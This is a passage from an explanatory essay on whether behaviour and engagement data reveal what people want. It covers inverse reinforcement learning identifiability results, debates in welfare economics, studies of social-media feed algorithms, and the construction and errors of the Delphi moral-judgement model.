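without changing what the person does. Here *s* is her situation, *s*′ is the situation that follows, *γ* is the discount on the next period, and *h* can be any function of the situation. The formula adds a bonus for getting into a situation and subtracts it again when she leaves. In the running example, *h* is 3 once she has run and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this potential shaping. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), no method can get rid of this ambiguity using the behaviour alone, because the data would be identical under either reward function. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to a much wider class of problems. It also allows the rewards to take any value in situations that the person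 never reaches, which is the difficulty with the monk who has never seen another life.

The two explanations lead to different predictions if circumstances change. If noisy new neighbours keep Ines awake so that running no longer helps her sleep, she will stop if she was running to sleep better, and carry on if she enjoys it.

Economists often resolve the ambiguity by assuming that they already know the reward of one option in every situation. If a person faces 10 situations with 3 options in each, researchers have 30 rewards to find, but her choices supply only 20 independent numbers, because the probabilities of her choosing each option in a situation must add up to 1. Assuming one reward per situation leaves 20 to find, and her choices are enough to determine these if the researchers also know how she discounts the future and what she expects to happen. For example, a study of people who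 read fiction in instalments assumed that giving up on a story has a reward of zero.

Rawat and Rust call this kind of assumption "far from innocuous". If readers are hooked and find it unpleasant to stop, quitting might really have a reward of −2. A chapter worth 1 more than quitting would then have a reward of −1, but the model would assign it 1. The model would fit the readers' behaviour perfectly whether the reward for quitting was really 0 or −2.

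### Any behaviour fits any reward

The third row of the cake table is a more serious problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could learn without assuming anything about how rational a person is. They divide the person into a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns what she wants into what she does and includes all her biases and mistakes. A pair fits if

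*p*(*R*) = *π*

where *π* is her policy, meaning what she does in every possible situation. They assume that the observer already knows *π* perfectly, so more observation cannot help.

Their first result is that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. This is because a planner can ignore the reward function and simply produce the behaviour. Ines's late nights are then compatible with a love of sleep, a hatred of sleep or anything else. A machine that tried to act on her behalf could therefore serve her badly. Whatever it did, it would fall short of the best outcome under some reward function that fits all her behaviour, and the shortfall would be at least half the largest possible.

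Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of the gap between "is" and "ought" that David Hume described. They also put it in terms of probability. How likely the behaviour is, given a reward function, depends on how likely each planner is:

P(*π* | *R*) = Σ P(*π* | *R*, *p*) × P(*p*)

In the first and third rows of the cake table, the strength of the evidence from the person's behaviour depends on how sure we are that she tends to choose what she likes, and that confidence has to come from somewhere other than her choices. If we are 99% sure, her behaviour is 99 times as likely if she prefers cake as it is if she prefers fruit. If we think she is equally likely to choose what she dislikes, the likelihood ratio is 1, and her behaviour provides no evidence about which she prefers.

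### Why simple explanations don't help

Scientists always have more hypotheses than their data can rule out, so they often favor simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's second result is that this doesn't work for inferring a person's preferences from behavior. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and by this measure three absurd explanations are among the simplest.

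| Explanation | Planner | Reward function | What it implies about Ines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | Always takes the option with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants everything she does, including staying up late |
| Fully anti-rational | Always takes the option with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She does the opposite of what she wants at every moment |
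| Indifferent | Ignores rewards and produces her behaviour | 0 for everything | She doesn't want anything |

Any explanation has to reproduce her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that does that. Each of these explanations adds only a few lines to that program. Even if we found the true planner and reward function, we could put a minus sign in front of both. The result would fit her behaviour equally well and be almost as simple, but it would imply that she wants the opposite of what she really wants.

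The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character. The result therefore holds only for "reasonable" languages, in which basic operations such as reversing a sign are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that sensible explanations of human behaviour are much more complex than the absurd ones. A sensible explanation would have to explain, for example, why seeing an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This argument remains a conjecture because nobody has a precise definition of "sensible". Even without it, the minus signs show that we can't determine what someone wants by choosing the simplest explanation.

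Examining a person's brain as well as her behaviour might help reveal what she wants. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. She calls his bet instead of folding. She may want to win his money and have worked out that her cards are probably better. Or she may be attracted to him, want him to win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the stronger hand. If we could read the procedure her brain uses to decide, we might see whether it relies on the odds or on Bob's manner. But we would have to know which parts of her brain represent the odds, and that requires interpretation too.

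We can often tell what other people want, and we often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which goals people are likely to have and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. For example, we assume that people generally try to get what they want. We can't derive these assumptions from observation alone, but Armstrong and Mindermann say that their result is "no reason for despair". They hope that a few such assumptions, with enough data, would allow us to infer the rest.

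### People who change their minds

A natural assumption to add is that people become more impatient as a reward gets closer. Many people would choose 110 dollars in 31 days over 100 dollars in 30 days, but when the thirtieth day comes they take the 100. Standard models can't produce this reversal, because they multiply rewards by the same factor for every day of delay. Psychologists often use hyperbolic discounting instead, which divides a reward at delay *t* by 1 + *kt*, where *k* measures impatience.

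Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate this with a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30, and *k* is 1. Before buying, the whole plan is worth

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

which is better than going home, worth 0. But once the person is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home. A "naive" person buys the membership and doesn't use it. A "sophisticated" person foresees this and never buys it. A "resolute" person buys it and sticks to the plan. All three have the same reward function.

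Even if we know that someone is naive and exactly how she discounts, we can't recover enough about what she wants from her behavior. Compare the person above with one who enjoys having a membership (1), mildly dislikes exercise (−1) and gets no benefit from it (0). Buying is also worth 1 to her, and exercising is also worth −1 once she is at the gym, so the two behave identically. If both became more patient and discounted by a steady 10% per step, exercise would be worth −16 + 27 = 11 to the first person and −1 to the second, so clearly the first should exercise and the second should not.

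Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is very general. In nearly every environment with a definite end, any true reward function has an alternative that predicts the same behaviour but would recommend different choices if the person discounted at a steady rate. This holds unless her actual impatience over the first step happens to match that rate. Even unlimited data from that environment wouldn't show which function is the true one. This matters because the choices a person would make if she were consistently patient seem a fairly good guess at what she wants on reflection.

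### Modelling people's mistakes

Some researchers have tried to build known biases into their models of choice. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) starts with the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model that assumes smokers choose what they value may predict her smoking very well and still be wrong about what she values. The paper's model combines the noisy-choice formula with hyperbolic discounting and beliefs that may be false, and it estimates a person's preferences and biases together.

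In their test, a simulated person walks around a small town and chooses somewhere to eat. She goes to a donut shop twice and to a vegetarian cafe once. A standard model infers that she prefers donuts. The new model gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the cafe, because her route to the donut shop suggests that she was heading for the cafe and gave in to temptation on the way. Taking a long detour to avoid walking past the donut shop is similar evidence, because the detour would otherwise be hard to explain.

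A probability of 0.59 isn't much better than a coin toss, but it shows that a model can infer a preference that goes against most of someone's choices. Evans and colleagues also showed 120 people earlier trips that suggested a preference for the cafe, then asked them to explain such routes. People favoured explanations based on giving in to temptation or avoiding it, which matched the model's inferences. This suggests that the normative assumptions built into the model are roughly the ones we make. That agreement supports the model, but it doesn't show that the assumptions are true.

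Nobody has a complete list of human biases, and a wrong model of them can be worse than none. Skalse and Abate argue that a full account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology, so every practical model will be partly wrong. They cite experiments in which wrong models caused large errors in the inferred rewards, though the errors shrank as the models improved.

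### Learning the mistakes from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to use a neural network to learn how people plan. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. She may have underestimated how long it would take, but in principle she could also have overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. To exclude explanations like the second, the researchers assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person is close to rational or that the person's goals are known for some of the tasks.

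They tested this on simulated agents that moved around a grid, some of them short-sighted, overconfident or prone to temptation. They used the inferred reward function to plan a new route, and measured how much of the maximum possible reward the route earned. The average was 67% when they assumed perfect rationality and 80% when they assumed noisy rationality. Learning the planner raised it to 90% if they knew some of the rewards and 86% if they assumed near-rationality. But using a neural network as the planner also lost some of the reward. For a perfectly rational agent, an exact planner achieved 98% and the learned ones about 87%. Neural networks have improved greatly since 2019, so this loss may be much smaller now.

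Better networks would still need assumptions. When Shah and colleagues dropped the assumption of near-rationality and trained the planner and rewards together from scratch, acting on the inferred rewards earned only about 3% of the maximum. Yet on new grids this version predicted 72% of a rational agent's moves, compared with 64% for the version that started from near-rationality. Someone who compared the two models only on how well they predicted new behaviour would have picked the one that had learned almost nothing about what the agent wanted.

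### Changing the setting

Experimenters can also change people's circumstances and see what they do. To find out whether Ines likes running, we could watch her in a week when running makes no difference to her sleep. Rawat and Rust report a 2021 proof that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments determines their rewards up to a constant, if the noisy-choice model is correct. That would remove the ambiguity about running and sleep, but without knowing the constant, we still couldn't tell whether Ines's options were good or bad overall.

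Researchers can make some predictions without resolving the ambiguity, because every reward function that fits the data implies the same answer. In two studies, researchers fitted a model of this kind to the control group of a field experiment, and it accurately predicted how the treated group would behave. This is good evidence that the models capture something stable about people, since they worked in conditions the control group hadn't experienced.

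But neither kind of experiment can rule out the anti-rational explanation. If we reverse the sign of both the planner and the reward function, we get the same predictions in every environment, including untried ones, because Armstrong and Mindermann's *π* already covers them all.

### Impossible, or in need of a premise?

These theorems show that behaviour can reveal what people want only when it is combined with premises from elsewhere. Rawat and Rust (2026) reach much the same conclusion about the whole field. Researchers must make strong, hard-to-check assumptions about rewards and beliefs, and their predictions depend on those assumptions. Economists are used to this problem. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) calls the question of whether data can distinguish a true model from its rivals the defining challenge of their kind of research.

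Some of the premises are very secure. In a study of professional tennis, economists assumed that players want to win, and inferred players' beliefs about their chances from where they served. That assumption doesn't need proof. It is similarly reasonable to dismiss the idea that Ines is anti-rational and eats because she wants to be hungry. We have no reason to take this possibility seriously, even though we can't refute it by asking her, because her answer is also behaviour and an anti-rational person might say the opposite of what she means.

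Cases are harder when several explanations are plausible. Ines may stay up because she doesn't much mind being tired, because she underestimates how tired she will be, or because she is impatient. Experiments could help tell these apart. If we told her how badly she would sleep and she went to bed earlier, that would suggest she had been underestimating how tired she would be. This assumes that people respond sensibly to information they believe, which is fairly easy to accept.

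Even complete success would not settle which of her preferences are "real". Suppose that at nine in the evening Ines wants to be asleep by eleven, and at eleven she wants another video. A hyperbolic model could describe both preferences accurately. Evans and colleagues would identify what she prefers by removing the discount for delay, which favours her preference at nine. That seems sensible for a smoker who wants to quit, but less obviously right for someone who plans every evening to work on her tax return and then decides to see her friends. In both cases, more data could show when the person changes her mind, but we would still have to decide which preference to count.

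## Do choices and clicks show what is good for people?

Even if researchers knew everything Ines prefers and had decided which of her preferences to count, they would still need a reason to think that getting what she prefers is good for her.

According to Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues in *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, when economists first turned from pleasure to preferences, they used preferences only as a proxy for happiness. Over the twentieth century, they say, economists lost sight of this and began to treat satisfied preferences as well-being itself. Hausman (2022) explains in *Enhancing welfare without a theory of welfare* that this view appealed to economists because they could leave it to individuals to determine what makes them better or worse off. A company that counts clicks to measure whether it pleases its users can easily make the same mistake and forget that clicks are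 only a proxy.

### Preferences as evidence

Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, give two reasons why well-being can't simply be the satisfaction of preferences. First, people don't always prefer what is best for themselves. A hungry person may prefer to give her sandwich to a starving stranger. Second, people's preferences can rest on false beliefs. In an example from Bronsteen and colleagues, a thirsty person wants to drink a glass of liquid soap because she thinks it is lemonade. Some philosophers deal with the second problem by counting only informed preferences, a view that still has supporters (see *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare*). Hausman and McPherson claim only that preferences are evidence of what is good for people, whatever well-being turns out to be.

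Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, sets out the three conditions that a choice must meet to count as evidence on this account:

1. The person has true beliefs about her options.
2. She is a competent judge of what is good for her.
3. Her choice is aimed at her own well-being.

Someone who rents a flat after visiting ten of them probably meets all three conditions. When Ines taps on another video at half past midnight, she doesn't know whether it will be any good, and she may not be aiming at anything. She might even competently judge that she would be better off asleep. On this account, the choice of a flat therefore counts for more than a click. This is a problem for companies, which have billions of clicks but know much less about their users' considered decisions.

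### People who have learned to want less

The second condition is the hardest to check. The economist Amartya Sen describes a beggar, a landless labourer and a subjugated housewife who are all satisfied with their lives. Hersch uses these cases to cast doubt on satisfaction ratings, but they cast just as much doubt on choices. Philosophers call preferences adaptive if people have adjusted them to what they can get. A woman whose family has never let her work may stop wanting a job, and turn one down when she has the chance.

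Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 90% of women in her position would refuse a job that was bad for them and 80% would refuse one that was good for them. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. Her refusal is therefore almost no evidence that the job would be bad for her, just as the monk's choice to stay in his monastery was weak evidence about what was good for him.

Some adapted preferences should still count, though. Someone who can no longer run and comes to love swimming seems better off. Researchers could check whether a preference appeared after a person's options shrank, and whether it lasts once she has more options. But the swimmer and the housewife both changed what they wanted because they had to, so researchers can't tell from a preference's history whether it is a healthy adjustment or a sign of deprivation.

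A video feed influences the preferences it learns from. People are more likely to follow accounts that the algorithm has already shown them. They also tend to explore too little, so an algorithm that learns from their past choices will underestimate how much they would enjoy something new. And a click reflects only a choice among the options on the screen. Docherty and Biega (2022), in *(Re)Politicizing Digital Well-Being*, argue that well-being depends heavily on conditions such as income, housing and access to health care, which users cannot choose in a feed.

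### Can we use the evidence without a theory?

Hausman accepts that economists need "some notion of what is good for people" before they can treat preferences as evidence of it. He thinks platitudes are enough, such as that enjoyment makes people better off and illness makes them worse off. Hersch reads him charitably as saying that economists can use platitudes to identify the kinds of situation in which people choose well, and then trust people's choices in similar situations that no platitude covers. One of Hersch's examples of such a situation is the choice between cotton and polyester for school uniforms.

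Hersch objects that platitudes support other measures equally well. It is also a platitude that people are usually good judges of how their lives are going, so satisfaction ratings are evidence, and so are reports of momentary feelings. When these measures disagree, an economist who refuses to adopt any theory of well-being has no way to choose between them.

Hersch's best example comes from a study of colonoscopies by Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman. How patients felt about the procedure afterwards had almost no correlation (0.03) with how long it lasted, but a correlation of 0.67 with the average of the worst pain and the pain in the last three minutes. Suppose one procedure causes pain of 8 out of 10 for ten minutes, and another does the same but adds five minutes at 2. The second involves more total pain (90 units against 80), but patients will tend to prefer it because the average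 of its worst and final pain is 5, against 8 for the first.

Hausman could reply that these patients fail the first condition, because they have forgotten how long the pain lasted. Researchers could test this by telling them that the second procedure is the first plus five more minutes of pain. If they changed their minds, we could discount their original preference without adopting any theory of well-being. But some might still choose the longer procedure because they want a less unpleasant memory. Their choice would be informed, and we couldn't say whether it was good for them without a view about whether the memory of the pain or the pain as it was felt matters more.

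Dan Haybron and Valerie Tiberius propose that policy should promote people's "personal welfare values" rather than their preferences. These are the things people value as part of their own lives going well. They are more stable than passing preferences and exclude what people value only for others' sake. A government can also defend such a policy to the people it affects. Haybron and Tiberius admit that people can be wrong about what is good for them, but think that people's combined views are the best evidence available.

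Hersch, in *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy*, replies that the proposal is most secure for values nearly everyone shares, such as health and freedom from suffering, but is least useful there because every major theory of well-being already recommends them. On disputed questions, we would need a standard for judging how often people's welfare values are right and for separating them from people's other values. Sarch (2015) similarly objects that Hausman and McPherson haven't yet shown self-interested preferences to be reliable enough.

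Hersch is right that we can't estimate how reliable a kind of evidence is without some cases in which we already know the answer. But we don't need a full theory of well-being to know the answer in some cases, and platitudes supply some of these. Hersch proposes a compromise for policymakers, which counts something as part of a person's well-being only if it is real and she experiences and endorses it. This excludes the experience machine and any videos that Ines wishes she hadn't watched. It seems to help little with Sen's housewife, whose experiences are real and who endorses them.

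### The inversion problem

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues describe a fictional "smart pantry" in *The Inversion Problem* (2023). It tracks what its owner eats and reorders it. The owner used to buy only small bags of Doritos because she can't stop eating them once a bag is open. The pantry detects how quickly the bags run out and orders larger ones. Its predictions are excellent, but she ends up eating far more Doritos than she wants to.

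Kleinberg and colleagues call this an inversion problem. The designers wanted to know a mental state, what the owner likes on reflection, but trained the pantry to predict a behaviour. To infer the mental state from the behaviour, they need a model of how the mental state produces the behaviour. More behavioural data can't replace that model, just as a submarine's sonar needs the physics of sound in water to turn echo times into distances, however many echoes it collects.

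The same problem arises when companies automate expert judgement. An algorithm that learns to read X-rays from radiologists' diagnoses will also learn their mistakes, which may be up to 25% more common at the end of a shift. As far as Kleinberg and colleagues know, developers typically don't record how long the radiologist had been working.

Their main evidence about social media is a study of Facebook's Feed, which ranks friends' posts by how likely a user is to engage with them. The researchers found that the Feed gave a lower rank to posts by friends of another race (in the US) or religion (in India), even though users said they were equally interested in those posts. The algorithm that suggests new friends didn't show this pattern. Because people think more carefully about adding a friend than about stopping at a post, the difference suggests that the Feed had learned a bias from quick,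 automatic reactions. In a laboratory version, putting people under time pressure seemed to increase the bias.

This is a good reason to distrust quick clicks, but it doesn't show that slow choices reveal what people truly want. Kleinberg and colleagues define preferences as what people would choose more deliberately, and concede in a note that nobody can hope to measure "true" ones. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* criticises the idea that people have stable, rational preferences beneath their mistakes. If people have no such preferences, inversion has nothing definite to recover. The pantry's owner would probably still be better off with smaller bags, but the case for them would rest on her health and her regrets rather than on a hidden preference.

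### Anchoring value to a button

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, carried out an inversion of this kind on Twitter (now X), using three days of data on notifications that recommend tweets. Their model contains an unobserved variable *V*, which is 1 if the user values the tweet and 0 if she doesn't. The company wants to know P(*V* = 1 | *B*), the probability that the user values the tweet given her observed behaviours *B*, such as clicks, replies and retweets.

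The researchers link behaviour to value through an anchor variable *A*, a behaviour whose connection with value they think they already know. They chose the "See less often" button and assumed that people never press it on a tweet they value.

A simplified example shows how an anchor works. Suppose users press the button on 1% of the tweets they value and 5% of those they don't, whatever else they do with them. If they value a share *p* of some group of tweets, the press rate for that group is

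rate = 0.01*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)

which gives

*p* = (0.05 − rate) / (0.05 − 0.01)

The company can see that users press the button on 1.4% of the tweets they retweet and 2.6% of those they click on. From this, one can estimate that users value 90% of the tweets they retweet and 60% of those they click on. These estimates depend on how often users press the button on tweets they don't value. If they do so only 3% of the time, the same data lead to very different estimates.

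| Tweets | Press rate | Share valued, if the 5% is right | Share valued, if it is really 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retweeted | 1.4% | 90% | 80% |
| Clicked | 2.6% | 60% | 20% |

Retweets are a better sign of value than clicks in both cases, but the company also needs to know how much better. A retweet is worth one and a half clicks in the first case and four in the second. The company can't find out which ratio is right by collecting more data, because it never sees which tweets people value.

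The full model rests on three assumptions about the anchor.

- **Value-sensitive:** whatever else users do, they press the button at different rates on tweets they value and tweets they don't. If the rates were equal, the formula for *p* would divide by zero.
- **No children:** pressing the button doesn't influence any other behaviour in the model. This is plausible because it is usually the last thing someone does with a tweet.
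- **One-sided conditional independence:** once someone has pressed the button, knowing whether she opened the tweet first says nothing more about whether she valued it.

Milli, Belli and Hardt prove that, under the first assumption, the observed data and the press rates P(*A* | *V*, *B*) allow only one value of P(*V* | *A*, *B*). The proof amounts to solving the equation above for every combination of behaviours. The other two assumptions make it possible to calculate the press rates from how often people value a tweet when they press the button, how often they value tweets overall, and how often they open or click on tweets of each kind.

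None of these can be observed either. The researchers set the first to zero and the second to one half. For the third, they compared notifications Twitter sent at random with ones an algorithm chose, and assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the algorithm's. They warn that this method is rough. If the algorithm had learned to attract clicks, people would click more on its choices without valuing them more, and the model would wrongly count some of those clicks as value.

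In the finished model, a click raises the probability that someone values a tweet from 50% to 65%, and a reply raises it to 93%. In an earlier version, most behaviours lowered the probability. The researchers traced this to people who click on a tweet to see what it is and then press the button, and they added the missing links to the model. They judged the result by whether it matched their expectations, for example that a retweet is a stronger sign of value than a click. This is a reasonable test of construct validity, but researchers can't learn much about where their expectations are wrong from a model they revised until it met them.

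Milli, Belli and Hardt say that the anchor and the structure of the model determine what "value" means. If they had used a button for reporting abuse as the anchor, *V* would have been closer to "not abusive". If the company behind Ines's feed asked her each morning which videos she was glad she had watched, *V* would mean something different. Each anchor that meets the assumptions yields a single answer, but the theorem doesn't show which answer is the best measure of well-being.

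Like one of Hausman's platitudes, an anchor therefore supplies clear cases from which to extrapolate. Hersch's objection also applies, since two sensible anchors may conflict. Ines has never pressed "See less often". A model that relied on that button might classify nearly everything she watches as something she values.

### What users say about their feeds

Researchers can also check what engagement reveals by asking people what they want. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like these.

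Although the algorithm had detailed records of what people engage with, users rated its choices only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the newest tweets (a standard deviation measures how much ratings typically vary). They rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the newest ones, and its political tweets also expressed much more anger. Yet in Twitter's own earlier experiments, people had spent more time on the site when the algorithm chose the tweets.

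A hedonist would look at how the tweets made people feel. The algorithm's choices left readers angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also happier. Anger rose about twice as much as happiness, though the study doesn't measure how much happiness makes up for a given amount of anger.

The researchers then built a simulated feed from the ten tweets each person had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's feed. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side, and less hostile because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. This is the opposite of what happened on Facebook, where people's stated preferences reduced the bias towards their own group. People may favour their own political side deliberately, in which case slowing them down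 won't help. However, the researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and few of those may have been civil tweets from opponents.

More recent evidence compares people's feeds with the values they say they hold. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X how important 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and achievement, were to them. A language model then labelled the values that posts expressed. People's rankings had an average correlation of 0.30 with how often each value appeared in posts from accounts they followed, and −0.15 with the values that the algorithm promoted. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study it disappeared for Republicans.

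Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, but replies hardly did, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people often reply to posts to argue with them, but they haven't tested this explanation with an experiment. X's algorithm has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so arguing with a post could bring more posts of the same kind. The evidence on replies is thin. The researchers recorded 961 labelled likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and replies made up under 7% of engagement.

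Even so, the finding is in tension with the anchor model, in which a reply meant a 93% chance that someone valued the tweet. Both results could be right, since people may not want to see fewer posts of a kind they enjoy arguing with, even if those posts express values they reject. Neither measure is quite what Haybron and Tiberius had in mind. The 19 values include protecting nature and caring for others, so a feed could conflict with Ines's values without being bad for her.

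### Beyond clicks

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using several behaviours that differ in how automatic they are. If people constantly click on a kind of post but rarely finish reading it, the clicks probably don't reflect what they want. They also suggest asking a small sample of users what they value, learning how the answers relate to behaviour, and applying the result to everyone else. Imperfect corrections can still help. Search engines improved once their designers allowed for the fact that people click on the top result partly because it is at the top. But the accuracy of survey answers limits any correction based on them.

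A newer approach is to have a language model infer people's motives. In *Behavior Latticing* (2026), Zhao, Yang and colleagues built a system that looks for patterns in records of what someone does on a computer. It might infer, for example, that a student asks a chatbot to do her homework because she has taken on too much, and that she would rather learn the subject. On a scale from −3 to 3, the system's conclusions scored higher than those of an existing method for depth (1.17 against −0.37) but lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72). In a trial with 12 people, participants rated an assistant that used such conclusions as better at meeting their underlying needs. However, people may give high ratings to an explanation that is flattering or merely plausible, and several motives could fit the same behaviour.

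What people want on reflection may still be bad for them. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) ask what a platform should do if a user has said she wants to see dieting videos, but the platform can infer that she has an eating disorder and research shows that such videos harm people like her. In this case, health data are better evidence of what is good for her than her clicks or her stated preference. Whether the platform should overrule her is a separate question, because she may also have a claim to make her own choices.

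Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, hope that algorithms can act as "thought partners" that help people bring their choices and considered judgements into line and reach their own conclusions. Ines might tell such a partner about her evenings, look at her sleep records with it and decide what she wants to do. Her decision would come closer to meeting Hausman's first two conditions than any of her clicks. But it would be good evidence only if the partner hadn't steered her. If the partner could have talked her into either option, we would learn very little from her decision about which one is better for her.

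## What do systems trained on moral judgements learn?

Ines also thinks it is wrong to design a feed that keeps people awake. Researchers have collected millions of moral verdicts like hers and trained models to predict them. A model could learn the principles behind the verdicts, or just which words usually go with "it's wrong". It is hard to tell which it has learned from its correct predictions, so its mistakes are often more informative.

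### Delphi and its training data

The best-known of these models is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues explained how they built it in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) and published a journal article, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, in 2025. Users typed in a situation and got back a short verdict, such as "it's good" for "helping a friend" and "it's bad" for "helping a friend spread fake news".

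The researchers trained Delphi on the Commonsense Norm Bank, their collection of 1.7 million judgements. Most come from an earlier project in which crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, read about everyday situations and wrote rules of thumb, for example that it is rude to run a blender at five in the morning. The situations came from places like the Dear Abby advice column and "Am I the Asshole?", a forum where people ask strangers whether they have behaved badly. The rest come from short stories with a moral and an immoral action, simple cases chosen because people agree about them, and social media posts that crowdworkers had labelled as offensive or not. The crowdworkers were mostly white, educated Americans.

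The collection contains far fewer than 1.7 million separate opinions, because about 87% of it derives from 292,000 rules of thumb. Software turned these rules into questions, combined them with background details, rewrote them in different grammatical forms and reversed many of them. For example, "It's okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend" became "It's wrong to turn down trips you don't want to attend", with "No, it's ok" as the correct answer. These changes help a model handle different wordings, but they add no new moral information.

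Delphi is based on T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters (the internal settings that training adjusts). For training on moral judgements, the researchers chose a version that already had extra training on common-sense questions, because judging whether someone may ask a child to touch an electric socket requires knowing that sockets are dangerous. The extra training improved accuracy at telling bad acts from acceptable ones only slightly, from 93.3% to 93.5%.

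### How accurate was it?

Delphi's accuracy on held-out items is usually given as 92.8%. The detailed results in the 2021 paper show that this figure is the average of two plausibility ratings. A new group of crowdworkers judged whether each of Delphi's written answers was plausible, with three people voting on each answer. They accepted 91.2% of its verdicts on situations and 94.3% of its answers to yes-or-no statements. Jiang and colleagues describe the 92.8% as the rate at which predictions match the original crowdworkers' labels, but plausibility is an easier test, because two different verdicts on the same act can both seem plausible.

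The table shows how often Delphi matched the original labels, and how often someone would have matched them by always giving the most common label.

| Task | Delphi | Most common label |
|---|---|---|
| Situations: good, discretionary or bad | 80.4% | 40.6% |
| Situations: bad or not bad | 93.5% | 66.1% |
| Yes-or-no statements | 98.0% | 50.0% |

Delphi labels acts as good, discretionary (up to the person) or bad. It chose the wrong label about 20% of the time, but was wrong about whether an act was bad only 6.5% of the time. So about two thirds of its errors were confusions between good acts and merely allowed ones. Jiang and colleagues merged these two labels because the boundary between them is often unclear. It is unclear for eating an apple, but much of moral philosophy is about the difference between what we may do and what it would be good to do.

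The researchers also trained a smaller model on 0.1% of the data, or about 1,400 examples. Its accuracy was 86.9%, compared with 93.2% with all the data. Since 1,400 examples are too few to teach a model what Americans think about funerals, lawnmowers and crying babies, it had probably learned most of this from the text Google trained it on, and the examples mainly taught it what kind of answer to give. If so, Delphi's verdicts also reflect the opinions of many people who never took part in the project.

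### Bears, drums and genocide

Delphi was most impressive on cases where a small change in the description of an act should change the verdict. Its verdict on killing a bear was "it's wrong", but killing a bear to save a child was "okay", and killing a bear to please a child was "wrong". A model that only counted pleasant and unpleasant words would struggle with this, because pleasing a child also sounds nice. The researchers wrote 259 situations of this kind, and Delphi got 88.7% of them right.

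Other changes exposed Delphi's weaknesses. It still rejected killing "a cute bear" but got the answer wrong for "an ugly bear". Practising the drums was okay at 12:00 and 12:15 but rude at 12:30. Torturing a cat in secret was cruel, but doing it "if others don't see it" was okay. Performing genocide was okay "if it creates jobs". Jiang and colleagues suggest that harmless phrases that usually accompany good actions sometimes flipped a verdict. Someone who understood why genocide is wrong wouldn't make that mistake, even if she had seen few examples of it. Delphi seems to have learned many reliable associations between contexts and verdicts, but no principle for determining which contexts matter.

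To test Delphi for bias, the researchers combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 kinds of people, in statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected a right, or accepted a violation of one, in 1.3% of cases. The rate was highest, at about 6%, for groups defined by wealth or class, such as poor and homeless people. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall rate fell to 0.2%. Some of the apparent prejudice may therefore have been a correct prediction that poor people are often denied their rights.

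Delphi also learned little about customs outside the West. It correctly classified greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but it classified eating with the left hand as normal in India, where many people consider it unclean.

Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi on examples partly because, they argue, this leaves less room for researchers' own values than starting from principles. They admit that some value judgements were unavoidable. For instance, they counted every human right that Delphi rejected as an error, a reasonable moral assumption that didn't come from the crowdworkers. Crowdworkers later corrected Delphi's answers to 78,131 queries from the public website, many of them about race and gender. Retraining Delphi on the corrected answers roughly halved the rate at which it rejected rights. Another version combined Delphi's predictions with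 ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". It did 3.7 points better on difficult cases from the website and 2 points worse on the original data. The researchers present these changes as steps towards John Rawls's idea that moral theory should work from both judgements and principles.

### What are the labels labels of?

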